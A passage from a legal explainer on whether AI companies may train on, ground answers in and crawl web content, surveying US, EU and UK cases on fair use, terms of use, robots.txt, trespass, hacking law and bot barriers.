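A court may find that training is fair use but grounding is not. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief in the *Times* case that supported neither side. Rijo reports that it argued OpenAI's training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Training uses an article as one example among a vast number, whereas a grounded answer uses a particular article because a reader wants its contents, which is closer to what Meltwater did.

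The most informative US ruling so far concerns Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and *The Guardian*, sued it in February 2025 over the output of its Command models, some of it written from pages the system had retrieved. They complained about copied passages and "substitutive summaries", which reword an article so fully that readers don't need it. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that Command puts "abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025).

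Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 to dismiss the publishers' claim over Cohere's summaries. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that she found the publishers had adequately alleged that the outputs resembled their articles in quantity and quality. At this stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true. The publishers have therefore shown that a rewritten summary can infringe, but not that Cohere's did. McMahon has not yet ruled on fair use.

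Companies that run answer engines also argue that the user does the copying, not the company. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity says it can't be liable for automated responses to people's prompts. The court in *Field* accepted a similar argument about Google's cached pages. But Google's cache stored and returned pages as their owners had published them, while Perplexity's system chooses the sources and writes the answer, so it is harder to describe Perplexity as a passive intermediary.

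### When an unpaid fee counts as harm

Publishers now sell licences to some AI companies, and they argue that a company that trains without one deprives them of income. As an argument about the fourth factor, this has four steps:

1. Harm to the market for a work weighs against fair use.
2. That market includes the fees people would pay for a licence.
3. The AI company copied the work and paid no fee.
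4. The owner has therefore lost money, and the copying is less likely to be fair.

Counting the unpaid fee as a loss to the owner assumes that the company owed it. That is true only if the copying was not fair use, which is what the judge is trying to decide. The same reasoning would defeat every fair use defence, because people who rely on fair use have not paid. A critic who quotes two lines of a poem has not paid the poet a fee either, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the review unlawful.

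Courts noticed this circularity long before AI. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), publishers sued an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit tried to avoid it by counting lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, so the court counted the fees Texaco hadn't paid. One judge dissented, partly because he thought the reasoning was still circular.

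The usual reply to the circularity objection is that a working market exists, and that reply has some merit. One traditional justification for fair use is that people could not practically find every owner and agree a price. An agency that sells permission in bulk removes that justification. The US Copyright Office similarly said in a 2025 report on AI training that where licences are available to meet developers' needs, the fourth factor will weigh against using works without one.

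But a market can also arise because buyers are cautious. A developer facing a possible billion-dollar judgment may pay for a licence that it thinks it doesn't need. If courts then treat the deal as proof that licences are normal, other developers will have to pay because that one was cautious. A contract may also include things unrelated to copyright, such as access to a paywalled archive, a fast feed of new articles or technical help, so its price doesn't show how much the buyer paid for permission to copy.

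US courts have not treated the existence of a market as decisive:

| Case | Use | Evidence of a market for licences | Did lost fees count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | Photocopying journal articles | An agency sold photocopying licences | Yes |
| *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) | Small concert posters in a history book | The owner licensed its images, and the publisher had offered to pay | No |
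| *AP v. Meltwater* (2013) | Extracts in a clipping service | Rival services paid AP | Yes |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, trial ruling (2025) | Training a rival search tool | A potential market for training data | Yes |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Training a chatbot | The authors argued that one existed or would develop | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Training a chatbot | Meta had discussed licences with publishers | No |

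The owners who won had evidence, beyond the unpaid fee, that the copying replaced something they sold. Texaco made copies instead of buying more subscriptions or photocopying licences, and Meltwater's clients read its extracts instead of AP's articles. In *Bill Graham*, the judges found that the book used the copied work for a different purpose, and held that a copyright owner cannot take over a market for transformative uses simply by selling licences in it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria applied similar reasoning to AI training.

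*Ross* shows why the distinction matters. Thomson Reuters had refused to license Westlaw to Ross, so it had not lost a fee it was willing to accept. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters's lawyers told the appeals court that Ross's payments to its contractor showed there was a market. Ross answered that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters had trained its own search product on them, which suggests that the headnotes had value as training data but not that anyone was selling them for that use. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted harm to the potential market for training data. As Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains, he also found harm to the legal research business itself. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, so Thomson Reuters could show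 harm without relying on licence fees.

A licence market is therefore better evidence of how much an owner has lost than of whether the user owed anything. Publishers have a stronger argument if they can prove that people read AI answers instead of their articles. Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI Overviews is useful evidence of lost visits, and it isn't circular. But it did not test whether people stopped clicking because the Overviews copied the articles' wording or because they supplied the facts. The distinction matters because the *Authors Guild* court refused to count sales that were lost because readers got facts without buying the book.

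### The European Union

EU law has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved its rights in an appropriate form. Both exceptions apply only to works that the user can lawfully access.

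A European site that validly reserves its rights can require a licence for training that would otherwise need none, but a US site can't override fair use this way. Article 4 may also cover the copying behind a search index, because the definition of mining is broad, though it doesn't permit anyone to display the text afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether Article 4's mining exception covers generative AI. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training is not in itself copying, because it records statistical patterns. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that training may well involve copying and that the exception does not suit generative uses. It relies on the three-step test, an international rule that allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the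 normal sale of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice may settle some of these questions. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of free, advertising-funded news sites, is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. A Budapest court referred four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges do not have to follow such opinions, although Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that they often do.

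Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, thinks the Court should not answer the training questions, since nothing shows that Gemini trained on Like Company's articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the connection "spurious at best". Szpunar still gives a provisional view, which partly disagrees with scholars on each side. He thinks that training involves copying, but that Article 4 generally permits it and the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. Developers would still have to respect reservations and, as Cornelißen reports, avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

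His opinion on answers is better for publishers. Article 15 of the directive, the press publishers' right that France used against Google, applies to online uses of news articles, and Szpunar considers grounding such a use. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, describes two ways an answer might infringe. The chatbot might have reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or its answer might reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports the article's facts does not infringe. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. This would largely defeat the argument Perplexity is making in New York.

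Google also argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone consent to their use in chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. Similar consent helped Google in *Field*, and Germany's highest civil court relied on it in 2010 when it allowed Google to show thumbnails of an artist's pictures. If the judges follow Szpunar, publishers who leave their sites open without objecting may be treated as consenting to search listings but not to AI answers.

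Like Company may still lose. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise it, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article. Rijo reports that Szpunar did not think this summary met his test. A summary with invented details copies less of the publisher's expression.

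Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers are able to bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. Before the opinion, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service and creators still get neither a say nor a fair share.

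In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because they could reproduce them in response to simple prompts, and that Article 4 did not excuse this. The ruling helps owners of works that a model has memorised. A model is less likely to memorise a news article that few sites repeat than a famous lyric.

### The United Kingdom

UK law is stricter. An exception introduced in 2014 allows text and data analysis only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs licences for the works it copies. But most large developers train elsewhere, and UK copyright does not apply to copying in other countries.

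Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in the UK over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, because the model did not store any of Getty's pictures. Getty has permission to appeal, but unless it succeeds, a developer can avoid the strict British rule by training abroad and offering the finished model in Britain.

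In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer preferred that option. It did not propose another exception.

British courts treated Meltwater's use of extracts much as the New York court did. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that Meltwater's clients needed a licence to receive its news reports, and that even a headline could sometimes have its own copyright. The Supreme Court later held that merely viewing a page on a screen does not need a licence, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2014.

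### Facts, users' posts and other things a site cannot license

Copyright covers how an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in an alphabetical list of names and numbers, however much work went into compiling it. Likewise, if a local newspaper spends three months uncovering a shortfall in the city's budget, anyone may report the size of the shortfall in their own words. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* think publishers must therefore prove either that chatbots use their prose or that AI dilutes the market for human journalism.

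American news organisations could once also rely on unfair competition law, which the Supreme Court applied in 1918 to stop a rival agency from selling AP's fresh news as its own. Little of this "hot news" claim survives. In 2011 the Second Circuit held that federal copyright law displaced the claim when banks sued a website for reporting their stock recommendations before the banks' clients could act on them.

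Many sites also publish text that belongs to someone else or to nobody. A newspaper that prints a news agency's report usually cannot license it to an AI company, because the agency owns it. Works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States. A US appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, so a site that publishes only unedited AI text may have nothing to license.

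The gap matters most for sites that host other people's writing. Reddit's users own their posts and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, so they can still let others use the same text. Reddit's terms also allow it to pass permission on to a paying AI company. But US law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement. If a developer copied a million posts without paying, the users could sue, but Reddit could not sue over their copyright. Few users would have the money or the inclination to sue. Reddit may have a thin copyright in its own text and in the way it selects and arranges posts, but a developer who wants the words of the posts doesn't need to copy either.

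Such a site has a better claim in the EU, where a separate right protects databases whose makers have invested substantially in collecting or presenting their contents. The maker need not own the individual entries. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a job site objected to a specialised search engine that copied and indexed its advertisements. The Court of Justice held that the site could prevent this only if the copying and indexing threatened its chance of recovering its investment. A search engine that sends visitors to the site is unlikely to threaten that, but a service that answers from the database without sending users to the site might.

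## Are robots.txt and terms of use legally binding on a crawler?

Copyright may not cover what a crawler's operator does with a page, and the site may not own the text on it. Many sites therefore also rely on robots.txt or on their terms of use, which they present as a contract governing visits. These terms often ban scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined a large public dataset of captioned web images used to train AI models. Of the English-captioned images from the 50 biggest source domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

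Publishing a ban on crawling does not by itself bind a crawler's operator. No US statute requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, and a rule in the file is not a contract, because the operator has promised nothing in return. The rule can help prove that the operator knew the site objected. To enforce a refusal or collect a fee without relying on US copyright law, a site needs a contract, a claim for interference with its servers, a computer misuse law or, in the EU, a valid rights reservation.

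### Agreeing by clicking and agreeing by browsing

A site can make visitors tick a box or press "I agree" before continuing. US courts usually enforce these "clickwrap" contracts, even against people who did not read them. With a "browsewrap" contract, the site only posts its terms, often behind a link at the foot of the page, and declares that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Most crawlers request pages without opening an account, so they encounter only browsewrap terms.

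US courts enforce browsewrap terms if the visitor either knew about them or reasonably would have noticed them, and then did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link at the bottom of every page did not bind a shopper who had never read the terms.

A company whose crawler comes back every day is easier to bind to a site's terms than a shopper. Verio, a web-hosting company, used a robot to query Register.com's database of people who had registered internet addresses, and then tried to sell them its services. Register.com's terms prohibited some of this marketing, but they appeared only after each query, when Verio already had the data. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit held Verio to the terms because Verio had seen them many times. The court compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand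 every day and notices the price sign only on the way out. After the first day, the visitor knows that the apples aren't free. A site can also make a crawler's operator aware of its terms by sending a letter.

An operator that has accepted a website's terms may still be free to scrape the site while logged out. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped web data and scraping tools, had accounts on Facebook and Instagram and had accepted their terms. Meta sued it for collecting public data from both services. In *Order Denying Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, issued in January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data. He read the terms as governing what people do as users of the services, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data, summarises the ruling as holding that Meta's terms do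 not prohibit logged-out scraping of public data. Meta dropped the rest of the case a month later.

The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and Meta has since extended its ban to automated collection by people who are not logged in. Broader wording does not help against a company without an account, because the site must still prove that the company agreed to the terms by browsing.

A site that proves a breach must also show what it lost. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued two nonprofits over the scraping of tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at a hearing in autumn 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages. If the terms set a price, the loss would be easier to state, because the site could sue for the unpaid fee.

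### A £500 charge in the terms

British publishers have begun to put a price in their terms of use. In June 2026, 31 UK websites announced that they had adopted a "search-only contract" (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*). The Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, wrote the contract and lets any site use it for free.

One of the first to adopt it was Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews, a site that tests consumer electronics. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers versus bots*, reports that OpenAI's bots once made 1.6 million requests to the site in a day, and that ChatGPT sent it about 300 visitors that day. Bot traffic took the site down several times, and bots still visit it about 200,000 times a day. Candr's chief executive, Chris Dicker, says that OpenAI ignored the site's robots.txt. Trusted Reviews has now replaced its requests to named bots with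 a notice that access "is governed by a contractual payment obligation".

*Helicopter Investor*, a trade publication, has posted the contract in full as its *Search Only Terms Contract*. Under it, anyone who requests a page accepts the contract and owes £500, which covers their visits for the next 24 hours. The publisher waives the fee for non-commercial reading and for search indexing. A search engine loses the waiver if it writes its own titles or summaries instead of showing the publisher's titles and short, unaltered extracts. Google rewrites some of the titles in its ordinary results, so under a strict reading even Google Search would owe the fee.

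Ponsford gives the usual price as £500 per article. If one company made all 200,000 daily requests to Trusted Reviews, each for a different article, it would owe £100 million a day at that rate, but £500 under the text that *Helicopter Investor* posted.

English law governs the contract, so an English court would first have to find that the crawler's operator had accepted it. English law lets people accept a contract by conduct. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a driver who overstayed in a free car park owed the £85 charge announced on large signs. But a harsh or unusual term needs especially clear notice. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), an advertising agency returned 47 photographic transparencies two weeks late, and the picture library billed it £3,783.50 under a condition printed on the delivery note. The Court of Appeal allowed only a reasonable fee because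 the library had not drawn attention to the condition. A publisher whose terms are behind a footer link might have the same problem, at least until it sent the operator a letter or a first invoice.

The court would also need proof of who fetched the pages. The Movement for an Open Web suggests questioning a chatbot to show that its developer has taken an article. The chatbot's answers may show that the developer has the article, but not that its own crawler visited the site. Dicker says many of the bots on Trusted Reviews belong to other companies, which appear to sell what they collect to AI developers. A contract binds only those who accept it, so OpenAI would not owe the access fee for a page it bought from a scraper.

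The court would also have to accept the amount. English courts do not enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The search-only contract is meant to avoid this rule by making £500 the price of access, which the publisher waives for approved uses. But paying the £500 gives an AI company no right to use what it reads, so the company could argue that nobody would buy access on those terms and that the fee is really a punishment.

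Publishers would also have to sue the right company. Under the plan, they would use the small claims process, which handles claims of up to £10,000, or twenty of these fees. The online service for these claims only accepts claims against defendants with an address in England or Wales, and the London subsidiary of a US developer may not be the company that runs the crawler. The office chairs that Ponsford imagines bailiffs seizing from Google's London headquarters might belong to a company that doesn't owe the fees.

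The PPA, a publishers' trade body that supports the contract, says in *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches 'Search only Contract' over AI Harvesting* that the contract lets publishers charge AI companies "quickly and easily". Dicker was more cautious in June, saying that Candr was collecting evidence and had not decided whether to send invoices.

### When federal copyright law overrides a contract

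A US site that proves it has a contract may still lose because federal copyright law can displace state-law claims, including contract claims. This is called preemption. JD Supra explains that under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state-law claim fails if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts rights "equivalent" to copyright. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) notes that appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as an extra element.

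X Corp. also sued Bright Data over posts copied from X. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. He separated X's claims about access to its servers from its claims about the copying and sale of data. The access claims failed because X had not described any real harm to its servers.

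Alsup dismissed the copying claims for a different reason, conflict preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. X's terms, like Reddit's, let users keep the copyright in their posts, so X has no right to stop others from copying them. Yet X's terms banned everyone from scraping the posts, while X sold access to the same data. Alsup reasoned that X was using a standard contract to claim a copyright owner's power to exclude others, without becoming the owner or taking on the legal burdens of owning what hundreds of millions of people post.

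Alsup found that this conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways:

- It interfered with the users' rights. Someone who posts a photograph may want others to copy it, and X would be able to stop them.
- It blocked fair use. A researcher could lawfully quote a post without its owner's permission, but would still have broken X's contract.
- It restricted facts, such as how many followers an account has, which the Act leaves free for anyone to copy.

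A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, praised this approach partly because it avoided many Ninth Circuit rulings that had refused to treat contract claims as equivalent to copyright claims.

X then filed a revised complaint that disclaimed any copyright in users' posts. In a second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order, from November 2024, Alsup (2024) replied that this only confirmed the conflict. He doubted that X was suing to protect its users' privacy, since it was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" of their content if someone paid. But he let the access claims proceed. X now alleged that scrapers had strained its servers and used fake accounts to reach posts that were not public. It also argued that, without Bright Data's tools, customers would have had to pay for X's official data feed. Alsup accepted the unpaid fees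 as a plausible measure of loss, but warned that the evidence might not support the theory.

In April 2025 Alsup also let Bright Data pursue antitrust claims over X's terms (Bloomberg Law, *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025). Two months later, the companies told him they had agreed in principle to settle, and he paused the case (Law360, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*). No appeals court has reviewed his preemption ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

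A newspaper that owns its articles is in a different position from X. Its terms do not take away anyone else's right to license them, so Alsup's first objection does not apply, although the points about fair use and facts still do. But when a publisher sues over the copying of work whose copyright it owns, its contract claim closely resembles a copyright infringement claim, which makes it easier to argue that the two are equivalent.

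Genius lost the search engine case closest to this problem. The site, which publishes song lyrics it does not own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into boxes above the search results. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics, and the same pattern appeared on Google. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim, because a promise not to copy lyrics was equivalent to copyright. It did not decide whether Google had agreed to the site's terms, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Seventh Circuit had reached the opposite result in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. That reasoning fits terms a user clicks to accept better than terms meant to bind every visitor.

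A court may enforce a promise to pay even where copyright law overrides a promise not to copy. In *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal* (2012), the Second Circuit let the creators of a television idea sue over an implied promise to pay for it, partly because the Copyright Act gives owners no express right to payment. A US site therefore has a better chance of enforcing a charge for entry than a ban on copying, if it can prove that the crawler's operator agreed to pay.

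### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit is testing whether a site can win on state law alone. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for using its users' posts to train Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists the claims as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contracts and unfair competition. Reddit could not easily have sued for copyright infringement because its users own the posts. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* said state law gave Reddit "more levers to protect their data".

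Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed. MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026) quotes her tentative view that Reddit's content might be the kind of material copyright covers, but that none of the claims sought rights equivalent to copyright. On 30 March 2026 she sent the case back to San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), she found that the claims concerned how and why Anthropic had accessed the site, strain on Reddit's servers, privacy promises to users and false statements by Anthropic.

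Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that preemption may not protect AI companies from such suits. That may overstate Reddit's chances, because Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had agreed to Reddit's terms or broken them. Anthropic can still argue in state court that enforcing the terms would conflict with the Copyright Act, which was Alsup's reason for dismissing X's claims. Reddit would also find it awkward to answer Alsup's remark that X only wanted to be paid, since Reddit sells licences to AI companies.

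### Strain on the site's servers

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which can include a server, and it does not require a contract. Bidder's Edge, a website that let people search several auction sites at once, crawled eBay about 100,000 times a day, roughly 1.5% of eBay's traffic. eBay blocked 169 of the network addresses Bidder's Edge was using, but it kept crawling through other computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The load was small, but he feared that other companies would start crawling too and together overwhelm eBay.

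California's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had emailed criticism of the company to thousands of Intel staff. The court held that this was not trespass because the emails had not impaired Intel's computers or deprived the company of their use. It added that eBay could not have won simply because others might imitate Bidder's Edge.

X's revised complaint shows what a site now has to allege. X said scrapers accounted for only 3% to 5% of its traffic overall, but for as much as 99% of requests to certain parts of the service. It said this caused failures and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. Alsup allowed the claim to proceed on those allegations.

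Most newspapers could not make such a claim against a crawler that fetches one page every few seconds. Trusted Reviews would have had a stronger case for the days when bots took it offline, if the dispute had been in California. Even then, a court would award the cost of the damage to the servers, but not the value of the reviews.

### Hacking law and hiQ

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. The leading case on whether it protects public web pages involved hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2017, LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop. hiQ sued, and federal judge Edward Chen ordered LinkedIn to keep allowing hiQ access to public profiles while the case continued.

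The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It reasoned that LinkedIn's public profiles had no gate, so hiQ had probably not accessed them without authorization, even though LinkedIn had told it to stop. The judges also warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies".

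hiQ nevertheless lost. In November 2022 Chen found that LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted, prohibited scraping and that hiQ had broken it. Contractors working for hiQ had also used fake accounts to look at pages behind the login. Chen left it to a trial to decide whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping by knowing about it for years. There was no trial, because in December hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It had by then more or less gone out of business.

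The Ninth Circuit read the hacking law narrowly again in August 2026. Amazon had obtained an order against Perplexity's AI tool, which shops on Amazon for users. The court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in the sense the law requires, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon has asked the full court to rehear the case. The decision may not help operators of AI crawlers much, because the tool acts for a customer rather than collecting pages for a company.

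### What counts as a refusal in the EU

European sites can refuse commercial text and data mining without proving a contract, by reserving their rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. The owner must do this expressly and, for material online, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The directive's preamble lists metadata and a site's terms and conditions as possible places for the reservation, but leaves unclear whether a sentence written for people is machine-readable.

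Two courts in Hamburg have given different answers. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset of almost six billion links to captioned images. The picture came from an agency's website whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. LAION won in September 2024 under the copyright exception for scientific research. The judges added that the agency's ban might well have been machine-readable, because AI systems can understand ordinary language.

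The appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but was stricter about what makes a ban valid. Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could read such a sentence and act on it automatically, so the ban was not a valid reservation and LAION could rely on the commercial exception too. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court. By its reasoning, the same sentence might be valid against a crawler in 2026, since software has improved, but the owner would have to prove that the software could read and act on it. Lee and colleagues' statement that robots.txt "is legally enforceable" in Germany is therefore too simple. A machine can easily read the file, but the file has legal effect only as a reservation, and only against copying that copyright covers.

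A site can also write its robots.txt too narrowly. The Dutch publisher DPG Media and other news companies sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring service that scraped their sites. Their robots.txt files disallowed particular AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that the publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome. A publisher that wants to reserve its rights against everyone should therefore disallow all crawlers and then list the ones it allows.

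That would keep out new search engines the publisher has not yet listed. A group at the W3C, a web standards organisation, has designed a separate signal that reserves data mining rights and can link to the owner's licensing terms. A site could use it to invite payment while leaving its pages open to search.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals. If they also run a search engine, the code encourages them to ensure that a site's reservation does not harm its place in search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code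 is voluntary and covers the collection of training data, so a publisher cannot use it to bill a company for grounding. A publisher can complain to a signatory, but the Commission, not the publisher, enforces the AI Act.

European law also leaves more room for contracts than US law does in one respect. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from the airline's website after ticking a box to accept its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that where neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the limits in EU database law do not stop its owner from restricting use by contract. Whether a crawler's operator has agreed to any terms still depends on national law.

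| Route | Where | What the site must prove | Fee or refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt alone | US | No separate claim; the file can show that the operator knew of the objection | Neither |
| Terms accepted by clicking | US, UK, EU | The operator agreed, and the terms cover the visit; in the US, that copyright law does not displace the claim | Both, if the terms set a price |
| Terms accepted by browsing | US, UK | The operator knew or should have known the terms and accepted them by its conduct; in the US, no preemption | Both in theory; a fee needs especially clear notice |
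| Trespass to chattels | US, mainly California | Unauthorised visits impaired the servers | Refusal, plus compensation for the damage |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | US | The operator got past a login or similar gate and caused at least $5,000 in losses | Refusal, plus compensation for those losses |
| Rights reservation | EU | The site owns the rights and reserved them in a valid form before the copying | Refusal, which lets the owner ask for a licence fee |
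| AI Act and code of practice | EU | The Commission enforces the Act, so the site can only complain | Refusal |

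## Is it unlawful to get past a website's bot barriers?

Contract, trespass and hacking claims are hard to win against a crawler that quietly reads public pages. A site can instead install a barrier that admits people and stops bots, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to show that a visitor is human. In the United States, getting past one may violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind. A federal judge has held that ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201. In July 2026, two other federal judges ruled in lawsuits over the same Google barrier. One dismissed the lawsuit before the court, and the other let most of the second lawsuit continue.

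### What section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 contains three main bans:

| Provision | What it prohibits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Circumventing an access control | An AI company gets past a newspaper's paywall |
| 1201(a)(2) | Making or supplying tools for circumventing access controls | A company sells software that gets past paywalls |
| 1201(b) | Making or supplying tools that defeat a measure protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy | A company sells software that removes a block on printing articles |

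A paywall controls who can read an article, while a block on printing limits what readers can do once they have it. Section 1201 bans tools for removing the printing block but not the act of removing it, because ordinary copyright law already covers the copying that follows.

A measure counts as an access control if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires people to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach a work. It doesn't have to be hard to defeat. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the owner's authority.

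Owners have a good reason to prefer this law to an ordinary copyright claim, because fair use may not be a defence. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit said that the DMCA does not cover what people do with a work after circumvention. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that circumventing an access control can be unlawful even if no infringement follows. But in a 2004 case about garage door openers, another appeals court required some connection between the circumvention and infringement. If other courts follow that decision, an AI company whose copying was fair use will have a much better defence.

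The damages can also be large, because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of the owner's actual loss.

### Ignoring robots.txt

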